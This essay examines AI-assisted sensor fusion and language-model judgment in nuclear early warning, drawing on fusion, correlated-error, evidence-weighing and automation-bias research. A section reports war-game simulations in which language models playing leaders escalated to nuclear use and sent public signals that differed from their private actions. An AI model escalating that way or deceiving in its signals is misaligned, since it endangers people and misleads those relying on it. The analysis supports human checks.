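Engineers can merge sensor data at three stages. At the first, a computer lines up the raw infrared images and radar echoes and feeds them to one neural network. The network can learn to recognise a missile from faint signs that mean little on their own, such as a weak heat source and a weak echo that move together. But it produces no separate result for the satellite or the radar, so an operator can see only the merged result.

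When data is merged at the middle stage, each sensor has its own network, which condenses its data into a list of numbers called features. Another network merges the lists and produces a verdict. This network can still detect many patterns that span the sensors, and the infrared images and radar echoes don't need to share a format. Operators can't interpret the features, but engineers can give each sensor's network an extra output that shows its own verdict.

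When the merging happens at the last stage, a separate program fully processes each sensor's data, and a rule or a person combines the results. Some random errors still cancel out, but faint patterns across the sensors' data have been lost by then. The operator can see exactly what each sensor reported, as dual phenomenology requires.

Hosseini, Vuckovic and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multimodal mmWave Beam Prediction under Sensor Degradation*, compared the first two stages on an unrelated task. A roadside radio mast had to choose which of 64 narrow beams would best reach a passing car, using a camera, a laser scanner (lidar) and the car's GPS position. (They call the merging of features "late fusion", a term that other engineers often keep for the merging of verdicts.)

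| Inputs and method | Correct first choice |
|---|---|
| Camera alone | 47% |
| Lidar alone | 45% |
| GPS alone | 45% |
| Camera and lidar, raw data merged | 46% |
| All three, raw data merged | 49% |
| All three, features merged | 48% |
| All three, features merged, with extra training | 50% |

Merging the sensor data gained at most three percentage points over the camera alone, and merging the raw camera and lidar data did slightly worse than the camera alone. In the extra training, the researchers trained each sensor's network to choose the beam by itself, through its own output, and randomly blanked out one sensor in 15% of the training samples. The final system could therefore give a separate beam choice for each sensor, but the researchers used only the merged choice.

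### What merging gains

The gain can be much larger when sensors are equally good and their errors are independent. The invented sensor's scores average 0 for harmless events and 4 for real launches. With its alarm set at 2, it gives a false alarm for 2.3% of harmless events and misses 2.3% of real launches. If a program adds the scores of two such sensors and sounds the alarm when the total is above 4, both error rates drop to 0.23%.

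The operators could instead require each sensor to pass its own threshold. If they want the two error rates to be equal, the lowest rate they can achieve is about 0.8%, with both thresholds at 1.35. Requiring two separate detections then causes more than three times as many errors as adding the scores.

However, when the program adds scores, one sensor can set off the alarm. A satellite score of 5 is enough even if the radar scores 0, its average for a harmless event. In the example, a harmless event would almost never score 5 on the satellite, but the bell curve doesn't account for a sunlit cloud that looks like a rocket. Such a cloud would set off the merged alarm, but not one that also required a radar detection.

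In *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, an article on China's nuclear warning system, Richter and Tom (2026) acknowledge that merging sensor data can reduce the effect of noise in any one sensor, keep the system working if a sensor fails, and speed up detection. Detection can be faster because two weak signals may together pass a threshold before either would alone.

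A program that receives data from every sensor can also compare the sensors continuously. If one radar repeatedly shows known satellites slightly to the left of where the other radars show them, it probably needs repair. With direct feeds from the early-warning satellites and radars, such a program could have flagged the false displays of 1979 and 1980 in seconds instead of minutes.

### How a score of 0.97 can hide a silent radar

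Suppose a program takes a weighted average of a satellite score and a radar score. In training, the satellite was the better guide, so it ended up with 97% of the weight. One night the satellite score is 1, meaning a certain attack, and the radar score is 0, although the radar is working and should be able to detect the missiles. The merged score is

0.97 × 1 + 0.03 × 0 = 0.97

On another night, both sensors give a score of 0.97, and the merged score is again 0.97. In the running example, the chance of attack is 1 in 190,000 when a working radar fails to confirm a satellite alarm, and 96% when both sensors raise an alarm. An operator who sees only the merged score can't tell these two nights apart.

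More elaborate rules can have the same problem. *Evidential Multimodal Transformers with Dempster-Shafer Fusion for Emotion Recognition* (2026) argues that averaging handles contradictory inputs badly, and that a better rule allows part of each input's belief to stay uncommitted. Suppose the satellite data assign 99% belief to an attack and the radar data assign 70% to no attack, with the rest uncommitted in each case. The rule multiplies 0.99 by 0.70 to get the share of belief in direct conflict, 0.693, and discards it, leaving 0.307. Of this, 0.99 × 0.30 = 0.297 supports an attack, so the final score for an attack is 0.297 divided by 0.307, or about 0.97.

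The computer calculates a 69% conflict between the sensors' verdicts, but the final score doesn't show it. Engineers could easily display that figure beside the score. The emotion-recognition system does keep a separate measure of conflict between its inputs.

Bayes' rule gives the right answer only with a realistic prior. If the system starts from the equal odds that developers often use in training, the satellite alarm raises the odds of an attack to 52,000 to 1. When the radar detects nothing, the odds fall a hundredfold to 520 to 1, which the screen still shows as a 99.8% probability of attack.

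Officers often know something that the program that merges the sensor data doesn't, usually about one sensor. They may have heard that technicians are repairing the radar, or that the sun is low behind the clouds over a missile field. To use this information properly, they need to know how much that sensor contributed to the merged probability, even if that probability is accurate.

### Networks that lean on one input

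The 97% weight in the example is invented, but real networks often depend heavily on one input. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research, which had found by 2018 that programs built to answer questions about pictures often guessed from the wording of the question and largely ignored the picture. Networks trained on several inputs together tend to rely on whichever is easiest to learn from, and some do worse than the best network trained on a single input. A high accuracy score doesn't show which input the network used.

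In missile warning, infrared would quite possibly be the easiest input for an AI to learn from, because satellites detect nearly every large rocket launch in their view, while most test missiles never pass through a distant country's radar coverage.

*Do Pretrained Backbones Transfer to Physical Sensors?* (2026) describes a test of this kind of dependence in systems for vehicles. The researchers trained networks on an ordinary camera, a depth sensor and an event camera, which records changes in brightness. They then replaced some of the inputs with black images. Every network performed much worse when only the depth sensor or only the event camera was left. The networks had apparently relied on the ordinary camera to make use of the other two.

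Some models rely less on an input when its quality drops. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026) gave models a picture and a text that contradicted each other, then gradually blurred the picture or scrambled the text. The models correctly shifted towards the clearer source, but the point at which they shifted varied between models and between sets of questions. An engineer therefore could not assume that a new model would shift at the right point.

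Merging data from a faulty sensor can be worse than leaving that data out. *Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026) reports that when a camera or lidar failed or drifted out of alignment, leading systems for mapping a robot's surroundings could lose 5 to 16 percentage points on a standard measure of quality, and sometimes did worse than the good sensor alone. A system that estimated how far to trust each sensor lost 1.2 points when sensors failed, compared with about 5 for a leading rival. *Diverse via bounded Agreement* (2026) found that partly corrupted signals from radio tags could do more harm than missing ones.

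None of these experiments involved missile warning, where some of the remedies that work for robots would be dangerous. *M3F-UAV* (2026), a system for drones, uses a detector to label each sensor as normal or failed, then removes the failed ones before merging the rest. If a similar detector wrongly labeled a radar as failed when it was correctly showing no missiles, it would remove the best evidence that an alarm was false.

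Other designs, such as *FuseAdapt* (2026), predict the features of a missing sensor from those of the remaining sensors. When inputs were missing, *FuseAdapt* beat the previous best systems by up to 11 points on a measure of image labelling. This may help a car in fog. But in a warning system, radar features predicted from satellite data would tend to agree with the satellite whether or not there were any missiles, so an officer who took them for radar confirmation would be counting the satellite data twice.

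### Would a second AI model count as confirmation?

Analysts may also use language models to interpret a warning, and a commander might ask a second model to check the first. The second answer adds less if the two models make the same mistakes.

Different AI models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. In one set, 71 models answered questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected by chance. In another set, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

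*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend in 130 models. Mistakes became more alike as models became more capable, even among models of similar ability from different developers. Two very accurate models will agree on most questions simply because both are right, so the paper used a measure of similarity that allows for this.

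Newer models also fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave mathematics problems to 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%. Chen had predicted only 2.3% from how often each pair of models failed together. With only 17 cases, the true rate could be from 3% to 8%, but the result suggests that testing models in pairs can understate how often they all fail at once.

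Adding more models therefore brings less than one might hope. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges labelled about 1,000 items, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

By the same formula, even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, but if their errors had been independent, we would expect fewer than one such item.

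Asking one model repeatedly helps even less. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates. For a typical model, averaging 30 answers reduced the error by only 1% to 2%, compared with the 57% to 85% expected if the answers had been unbiased and independent.

Of these tests, forecasting is probably the closest to judging a foreign government's intentions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. For human forecasters, the correlation is typically 0.1 to 0.3. GPT-4o is now an old model, but the trend Kim and Goel found gives no reason to expect better models to be more independent.

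Suppose a language model detects 95% of real attacks and wrongly reports an attack in 5% of harmless events. A report of an attack then multiplies the odds of a real attack by 0.95 / 0.05, or 19. If a second model is equally good and makes independent errors, its report of an attack multiplies the odds by 19 again. If it instead repeats half of the first model's false alarms, its report multiplies them by only 0.95 / 0.5, or 1.9. But if that second model reported no attack, the odds would still fall to a tenth of their level after the first report, because 0.05 / 0.5 is 0.1.

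A second model is therefore more useful for raising doubts than for confirming an attack. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), for example, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, so the vote discarded some correct dissenting answers.

Even a completely independent model can't replace a second sensor. If two models analyze the same false satellite report, there is still no separate measurement to check the report against.

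### China's research on merged verdicts

China has built infrared warning satellites and large ground radars, so it could require both to detect an attack before China fires back. Richter and Tom think it probably has no such requirement. The question is more urgent because the US Defense Department believes China is preparing to launch a counterstrike before an enemy's first warhead explodes.

Much of Richter and Tom's evidence comes from technical papers. Researchers linked to the Korla missile test complex in western China designed a system that combines data from many sensors to recognise ballistic missiles faster and more automatically. Other researchers with ties to the Chinese military used AI-assisted models to combine measurements from several sensors into one output. Some Chinese analysts expect AI to help tell real alarms from false ones and to give leaders more time. Richter and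 Tom also cite a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese-language technical writings on AI, which found that the writers, unlike American military analysts, worried mainly about missed detections.

The Chinese military has asked companies to develop data-fusion algorithms and tools to improve sensors, according to *China's Military AI Wish List*, in which Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul examined thousands of technology requests the military published in 2023 and 2024. These tools were for military use in general, not specifically for nuclear warning.

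Richter and Tom argue that merging sensor data can weaken dual phenomenology in two ways. To apply this rule of confirmation by two kinds of sensor, a command centre must know which kind made each detection, and a merged verdict can make this hard to trace. Under time pressure, operators could also accept a merged verdict with a high confidence score instead of waiting for two separate systems to agree.

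They list three signs that would suggest China does keep an independent check:

- Merged results only advise or support the operators, and do not form the basis for using nuclear weapons.
- Separate algorithms assess the data from each type of sensor, an arrangement they call "dual algorithms".
- Chinese leaders or political writers pay more attention to the risk of false alarms.

They found few of these signs in Chinese military writing. But they say it is hard to judge with high confidence whether China has the rule, and that research on merging sensor data does not prove China lacks it.

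That caution fits the evidence better than their summary that the safeguard is likely absent. A government probably wouldn't publish its conditions for a nuclear launch in engineering journals, so their absence there is weak evidence that they don't exist. Some Chinese writers are clearly aware of the danger. A 2021 article in the military newspaper *PLA Daily* used the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automated retaliation, although a ban on automation would not by itself require a second sensor. American research on merging sensor data is also extensive, yet the United States has a dual phenomenology rule.

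### American projects

The most ambitious public example is the AI software that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) requested from companies in September 2026. It would merge live video, satellite imagery, radar data and classified intelligence reports into one picture of space and missile threats. It would show results within five seconds of receiving the data, and preferably within two. This might save most of the half-minute that assigning the threat label took in 1985, according to Marsh's figures.

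The plan requires the software to show its reasoning, a confidence score and where its data came from. An operator could then see which sensors contributed to an alert. But a list of sources doesn't show how much each one counted. In the 0.97 example, the list would name both the satellite and the radar, which might look like confirmation.

Including intelligence reports also makes it easier for an officer to count political tension twice, because a report of rising tension may already have raised the merged score. To avoid this, the officer needs a score based on the sensors alone.

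DIU's text does not mention nuclear warning. The alerts may go to analysts or directly to automated systems. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) describes the plan mainly as an aid to missile defence. It also reports that the defence company Northrop Grumman announced a partnership with the AI firm Camgian in July, and that BAE and Scale AI are working together on similar tools. The US military's Maven Smart System already helps merge sensor data and track objects, according to RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore.

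The case for merging sensor data is stronger in missile defence than in a decision to retaliate, because firing at a false target wastes an interceptor, while waiting too long may mean losing a city. But strategic and theatre warning already share satellites, so a merged assessment from a missile-defence system could also reach the officers who assess a nuclear attack. They might mistake it for a separate source. RSIS adds that faster warning may leave less time to interpret the evidence and consult others.

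### Keeping a separate report for each sensor

One way to benefit from AI without losing the second check is to build a complete model for each type of sensor. The satellite model receives only satellite data, the radar model receives only radar data, and each sends its own report to the command centre. A third program can merge the two reports, but its result is only advice. NORAD's commander could then report high confidence only if both separate reports showed an attack, regardless of the merged score.

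Separate models can still share errors. Because there has never been a real mass attack to learn from, developers might train both models on the same simulated attack, which could give them the same wrong assumptions. Using different simulations and development teams would help, but the 1986 experiment with 27 separately written programs suggests that some shared mistakes would remain.

Engineers also have to limit what one model passes to the other. Using satellite data to direct the radar's search is useful, but if a satellite alarm also lowers the radar's threshold, the radar's confirmation becomes weaker evidence. With the bell curves used earlier, lowering the threshold from 3 to 2 reduces the likelihood ratio of a radar alarm from about 620 to 43.

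Displaying the separate verdicts may not be enough, as Mishra and colleagues found in an experiment with 240 people. Each participant judged whether the prices of 16 used cars were reasonable, with advice from an AI model based on photographs and technical details. Some saw only the model's overall verdict. Others also saw one verdict based on the photographs and another based on the details. The researchers chose the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time both when these two verdicts agreed and when they disagreed.

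| | Overall verdict only | Separate verdicts shown |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts agreed: followed correct advice | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Verdicts agreed: rejected wrong advice | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Verdicts disagreed: followed correct advice | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Verdicts disagreed: rejected wrong advice | 46.2% | 46.7% |

Seeing the verdicts made participants follow the advice more often when the verdicts agreed, even when the advice was wrong, but made almost no difference when they disagreed. Both verdicts came from the same AI model, so participants may have mistaken their agreement for independent support.

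Unlike these participants, warning officers are trained. Agreement between a satellite and a radar is also strong evidence of an attack, whereas agreement in the experiment meant nothing. The participants never found out whether their answers were right, so they couldn't learn how much weight to give a disagreement. Still, the result is a good reason not to rely on officers to notice when two numbers on a screen differ. Mishra and colleagues suggest explaining why the verdicts conflict and what that means for the advice's reliability.

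A warning display could do this in plain words: "Satellite reports launches. Radar is working, covers the expected path and shows nothing." If the missiles could not yet have reached the radar's field of view, the display would show that and the time when the radar should detect them. Until then, the merged score could still be useful for alerting staff and deciding which checks to make first.

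## Can a language model, or a person using one, judge the context?

Even if the screen shows each sensor's report separately, somebody still has to judge whether an attack is plausible. In 1995, that would have meant finding Norway's letter and considering whether anyone had a reason to attack Russia that week. A language model is an obvious candidate for this work because it can read thousands of pages in the time an officer needs to read one.

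Whoever judges the context must decide how far to trust each source, notice when several reports have the same origin, estimate what the other government intends, and state how uncertain the answer is, all within minutes.

A language model can greatly overestimate the chance of an attack if it counts copies of the same news story as separate evidence. In the running example, the chance is 1 in 1,900 after satellites report an attack. Suppose a news story about troop movements is three times as likely before an attack as at other times. The story raises the chance to about 1 in 640. If ten websites reprint it and the model counts every copy as new evidence, the model multiplies the odds by three ten times and arrives at 97%.

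### Repeated reports

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, tested whether models avoid this mistake. In each problem, a statement is either true or false, and two sources each send three reports about it. Every report has a 65% chance of being right. The three reports from one source err independently in some problems, are identical in others, and have one of two intermediate levels of dependence in the rest. The prompt gave all the probabilities needed to calculate the exact answer with Bayes' rule.

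Claude Opus 5.5 came within a tenth of a percentage point of that answer on all but two of 2,976 problems, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so on all but one. Two smaller models did much worse. Claude Haiku 5.5 treated three identical reports as worth 2.9 independent ones, and GPT-6 Luna often just repeated the prior probability.

Officers rarely have numbers for how much reports depend on each other. With those numbers, Opus 5.5 and Sol both came close to the exact answer in all 998 problems. When the researchers described the dependence only in words, Opus 5.5 came equally close in 319 problems and Sol in 435. This comparison is a little harsh, because nobody could calculate the exact answer from words alone, but an officer in a crisis would be working from words too.

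An instruction to count each source only once helped Haiku when the reports were copies. It made Opus and Sol less accurate when the reports were independent, because both models followed it faithfully and discarded good evidence.

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, used older and smaller models and something closer to real news. They showed each model 80 false claims about invented people, backed by reports from invented news outlets. The table shows how many of the claims each model accepted:

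| Model | One report | Three identical reports | Three identical reports, with a note that they are one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The models had no way to know which claims were true, and they accepted true ones about as often as false ones. The experiment therefore measures only how much weight they gave to repetition. Gemini 2.5 Pro also responded to a table that traced every report to the same wire story, and then accepted 1% of the claims. But it accepted all 80 claims when the three reports used different words, and still accepted 36% when a note explained that they were rewrites of one story.

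A model may recognise that sources share an origin but fail to allow for it. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) found that models gave too much credit to medical papers from a single clinical trial, even when they could identify the connection.

### Unreliable and forged evidence

Models can show the same gap when they judge how reliable a source is. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave 13 models scenarios in which two sources disagreed. One source had been right in seven of its last eight reports and the other in four. The researchers then swapped the two records and measured how often the model's choice changed with them. These are the results for four of the models on the most tightly controlled scenarios:

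| Model | Identified the more reliable source | Shift in choices after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points |

GPT-6 Sol did worse than GPT-5.4 in one set-up. Whether two reports shared an origin changed GPT-6 Sol's choices by less than one point and GPT-5.4's by 70. In another set-up, it changed GPT-6 Sol's choices by 42 points. An engineer therefore cannot safely assume that a model that uses one kind of clue well will use the others well.

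Forged evidence may also look more careful than real evidence. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) wrote workplace message threads in which four sources gave conflicting estimates. In one version, an analyst cited data on 2,400 customers with a margin of uncertainty 0.06 percentage points wide, when it should have been about 3.5 points wide. Each of the six language models tested identified this flaw at least 95% of the time when reviewing the claim by itself.

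When the models had to weigh all four sources, they largely ignored the fact that the analyst's statistics were impossible. Across three subject areas, adding impossible statistics to the analyst's message increased the analyst's influence about 74% as much as adding valid ones did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the margin suspicious in its reasoning but still gave the analyst significant weight.

Pradhan and Goley also tried a checklist that named the exact statistical checks to make. They conclude that it produced blanket scepticism, because it reduced trust in valid figures as well. But in their results, three of the six models (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.5) lost more trust in impossible figures than in valid ones. On a scale where 0 means agreeing with the other sources and 1 means agreeing with the analyst, Opus 4.5's score fell from 0.67 to 0.28 for impossible figures, but only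 from 0.68 to 0.50 for valid ones. The checklist's bigger weakness is that someone must know in advance which flaw to look for, and a forger can choose another.

Kawada and Kellis ran more than ten million trials on 12 models for *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) and found an even wider gap between checking information and using it. In some logic problems, models that had correctly rejected an answer when asked to check it still adopted it 93% to 100% of the time when an outside source supplied it. General instructions may not solve this. *ConflictScore* (2026) reports that prompting models to balance conflicting evidence brought only limited gains, and that models tend to merge or overlook contradictions in long inputs.

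The newest models in these tests did very well when the prompt stated the evidence in numbers. None of the tests included the strongest models of late 2026 or used a missile warning.

### Forecasting what a government will do

Estimating intent is a form of forecasting, and researchers can score forecasts. In October 2025, the best language model on ForecastBench, a public test that includes political questions, was still less accurate than expert human forecasters. GPT-4.5 had a Brier score of 0.101 and the experts had 0.081, where the score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Newer models may match the experts.

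Even matching the experts' Brier score exactly would give little reassurance here, because the score barely measures skill at judging very rare events. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of an attack in the next ten minutes at 1 in 100 million and another puts it at 1 in 10,000. If no attack comes, their scores differ by about 0.00000001. But a satellite alarm would raise the first estimate to 1 in 1,900 and the second to 84%.

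### The crisis simulations of 2026

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games against each other and against copies of themselves, with 329 turns in all. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war.

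| Share of a model's games in which it | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the level of tactical nuclear use | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Reached the level of threatening a strategic nuclear attack | 64% | 36% | 29% |
| Reached full nuclear war | 0% | 14% | 7% |

Gemini chose full nuclear war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the simulation randomly escalated an already extreme choice. No model chose any of the eight options to concede or surrender, even when it was losing.

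GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a time limit. Payne notes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the time limit may not explain the whole difference. Still, anyone who tests an assistant for a warning centre should test it under a deadline.

These results bear only indirectly on false alarms. The models were trying to win a game in which every reported attack had actually happened, whereas an officer facing an alarm has to find out whether there has been an attack. A model that plays a cautious national leader could still mistake sunlight on a cloud for a missile launch, and one that plays a reckless leader could recognise it. The rates of nuclear use therefore don't measure how often a model would believe a false warning.

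The simulation's accidents were its closest equivalent to a false alarm, though they resembled an unauthorised launch more than a sensor fault. The program occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one and informed only that model. This happened in 86% of games. The opponent was shown the more aggressive action, not the intended one, and had no second source to check.

The models' predictions are more relevant because they show how well each model anticipated its opponent's actions. In open-ended games, the forecasts missed by an average of 85 points for Claude, 97 for GPT-5.2 and 149 for Gemini, on a scale where full nuclear war was 1,000. GPT-5.2 tended to underestimate aggression and Gemini to overestimate it, so an officer relying on them for a prior probability could get quite different answers depending on the model. In one game, Gemini noted that its opponent's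 "crying wolf" might hide preparations for a real strike but, like the models that identified impossible statistics and used them anyway, it still predicted only a threat. The game ended that turn in a nuclear strike.

### How people respond to a machine's advice

A human officer might catch such errors, but people tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which researchers call automation bias. In 2003, failures in the Patriot missile batteries' automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) write in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* that the crews' established practice of favouring automatic settings made the accidents more likely.

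Their own experiment involved 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. They then received a recommendation, described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Some recommendations were wrong.

Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was highest, at 25%, among those with a moderate background in AI, compared with 20% among those with the least and 16% among those with the most. When the adviser was described as "still undergoing testing", participants followed an AI more often than a human.

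Many of these participants had good reason to follow advice, since the group averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in the practice rounds, barely better than guessing.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier study. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials with AI advice, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. Counting only trials in which the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8% and 18%.

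The cadets were also better at the task, with 77% correct in practice compared with 52% for the other group, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for accuracy in practice. Military training may explain the difference, though the study could not show that. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. That figure is hard to interpret because the number of trials suggests it includes cases where participants already agreed with the advice.

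No participant in either study believed that a wrong answer could start a war. Participants also gave their own answer before they saw the recommendation, and an officer who sees a machine's recommendation first might rely on it more.

Sharon Weiner and Moritz Kütt, who study nuclear policy, used virtual reality to simulate that pressure more closely. Their participants play a US president who learns of an incoming nuclear attack and has only minutes to choose from a set of prepared responses. In early trials, about nine in ten chose to fire nuclear weapons. The experiment shows that a warning and a short list of options can push ordinary people strongly towards retaliation. But the participants had no AI assistant, and their task was to respond to the warning, so the experiment doesn't show whether an assistant would help someone identify a false warning.

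People's choices can depend on which options they are shown. *AI doesn't need ‘superintelligence’ or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) describes a survey of nearly 3,000 American adults about an imagined war with Iran. When people saw only one nuclear option, 31.6% supported a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians and 27.6% supported one that would kill two million. When they saw both, support for the larger strike fell to 5.1%, but total support for a nuclear strike rose to 40%. An AI assistant could therefore influence a leader by choosing which options to present, even if all the information it gave was accurate.

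### More time, or undue authority?

*What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025) argues that AI could give leaders more time to decide and to calm a crisis, because it can find patterns faster than people and analyse more data. In Barrett and colleagues' model, about 40% of false alarms about submarine-launched missiles last longer than the time available for a decision. If an AI assistant cut the average time needed to identify a false alarm from 3.5 minutes to two, that share would fall to about 20%.

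If this view is right, officers with an assistant should recognize false alarms sooner without dismissing more real attacks. None of the experiments above tested this. During the 1995 alarm, a program that could search the Russian foreign ministry's mail might have found Norway's letter in seconds, but one connected only to the military's files would have found nothing if the letter had never reached them.

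Sceptics make two objections. The first is that AI lacks essential context. Messmer also raises this, because there is little data from nuclear crises to train on and each crisis depends on the history of the countries involved. The second is that language models are "too brittle, skewed, and opaque" for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions, as Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, puts it in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025). On this view, we should expect models to fail on unusual cases even when they do well on ordinary tests.

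The evidence is mixed. Shanahan wrote before the release of the models that almost exactly matched Bayes' rule, but even those models were much less precise when given only verbal descriptions. People also lack data, since no officer has experienced a nuclear missile attack.

The other objection is that people give weak evidence too much authority when it comes from AI. In *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, Nazir and Imtiaz (2026) imagine an official who learns from an AI system that a launch is 94% probable but cannot reconstruct its reasoning. Petrov could doubt his computer because he knew how it worked. The 94% figure might also greatly overstate the chance of an attack. If the model was trained on equal numbers of attacks and harmless events, the evidence would multiply the odds of an attack by only about 16, raising the chance from the running example's prior to about 1 in 6 million.

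This objection has the best support so far. Some people, including some with military training, follow wrong advice they could have checked. A chatbot's error about a Chinese ship's cargo nearly led to a boarding. Shanahan fears that leaders may not know AI has shaped what they are reading. More accurate models would reduce the problem but not remove it. Slovic and Lin point out that even if an AI correctly detected missile launchers moving, a worried official might still misjudge what the movement means.

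### An assistant that does not decide

An assistant could help without estimating the chance of an attack. It could first list missing confirmations, such as a radar detection that is not due yet or a search of launch notices that nobody has done. Ordinary software could track the sensors. A language model would be more useful for finding a launch notice in a foreign-language letter, as long as the officer could open the letter and check it.

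The assistant could also group reports by origin, so that ten articles based on one wire story appear as one item. Zhang and colleagues found that presentation affects models as well as people. For one Qwen model, swapping the sources' track records changed its choices by only 1 point at first. The effect rose to about 26 points after the researchers restated the relevant facts, and to 64 when they provided an organised record and a written rule for weighing evidence. The same changes had almost no effect on how a smaller Qwen model used track records, so engineers would have to test each model separately.

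According to research that Kahn and colleagues cite, the best designs encourage people to check independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. A link to the radar track would therefore probably be safer than a fluent paragraph about why the track is convincing.

Finally, the assistant could make the case that no attack is under way. In 1983, it might have suggested that sunlit clouds caused the alarm and advised the officer to check a satellite with a different viewing angle.

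An assistant told to argue against an attack will do so whether or not missiles are coming, so its argument is not itself evidence. Officers should change their estimate only in response to facts they can check. An attacker could also plant a harmless explanation, so the assistant should always name an observation that would prove its explanation wrong and the time by which officers could make that observation.

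Nazir and Imtiaz favour a "default-to-delay" rule, under which unusual data automatically slows the system down instead of speeding up the alert. This makes sense for the step that takes an unconfirmed alarm to a president, but not for the calls to sensor sites, which officers need to make at once. If the assistant's work goes up the chain of command, Shanahan's minimum requirement is that the assessment disclose the use of generative AI, so that its readers know what they still have to check.

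## What have states done to keep these checks in place?

An officer can check a warning against a second sensor only if the country has one that works. The United States has infrared satellites that cover the whole globe and radars to check their readings. No other country has comparable coverage, as Washington Monthly reported after Vladimir Putin raised Russia's nuclear alert level during the war in Ukraine.

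### Russia's satellites and radars

Russia launched the first of its Tundra satellites, which replace the Oko satellites, in November 2015. Podvig's running list of Russian equipment, *Early warning*, records six Tundra launches and four satellites that may still have been working in January 2026. Four are probably enough to keep every likely launch area in view, but reliable detection would probably take all ten planned satellites. The satellites send their data to Serpukhov-15, where Petrov was on duty in 1983, and to an eastern centre near Komsomolsk-on-Amur.

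Even the figure of four is uncertain. At the end of 2025, orbital data suggested that perhaps only one satellite still worked, because the others had stopped making their regular orbit corrections. Other trackers then noticed that all four had begun to drift west at about the same time, and that the usual radio signals continued. Four satellites are unlikely to fail together, so a planned move seems more likely, but orbital data can't show whether their infrared detectors are working.

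Experts also disagree about whether Russia's Tundra satellites can look down and pick out a missile against the Earth's surface, as American satellites do. Satellites that can do this detect a missile earlier and can cover far more ground than those that watch the edge of the Earth, as the old Oko satellites did. Postol concluded from the Tundra satellites' orbits that they still watch the edge. He told Washington Monthly that two or three satellites would be enough if they could look down, and that Russia had nine. Podvig told the magazine that the Tundra satellites "appear" to be able to look down, but he gave no hard evidence.

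Postol's count of nine Tundras matches the size of the old Oko network, but Russia has launched only six Tundras. The satellites' drift also slightly supports Podvig's view, because an Oko satellite had to hold its position precisely to keep the missile fields at the edge of its view. If the Tundras are working while they drift, they probably look down.

Russia's radar network is in better condition. Podvig's list shows 15 working early-warning radars at 11 sites, one of them in Belarus. The real number may be lower, because it is unclear whether the two listed radars at Armavir have worked since the Ukrainian drone attack of 2024. It is also unclear whether the old radar at Olenegorsk, which detected the Norwegian rocket in 1995, is still in use while Russia builds its successor.

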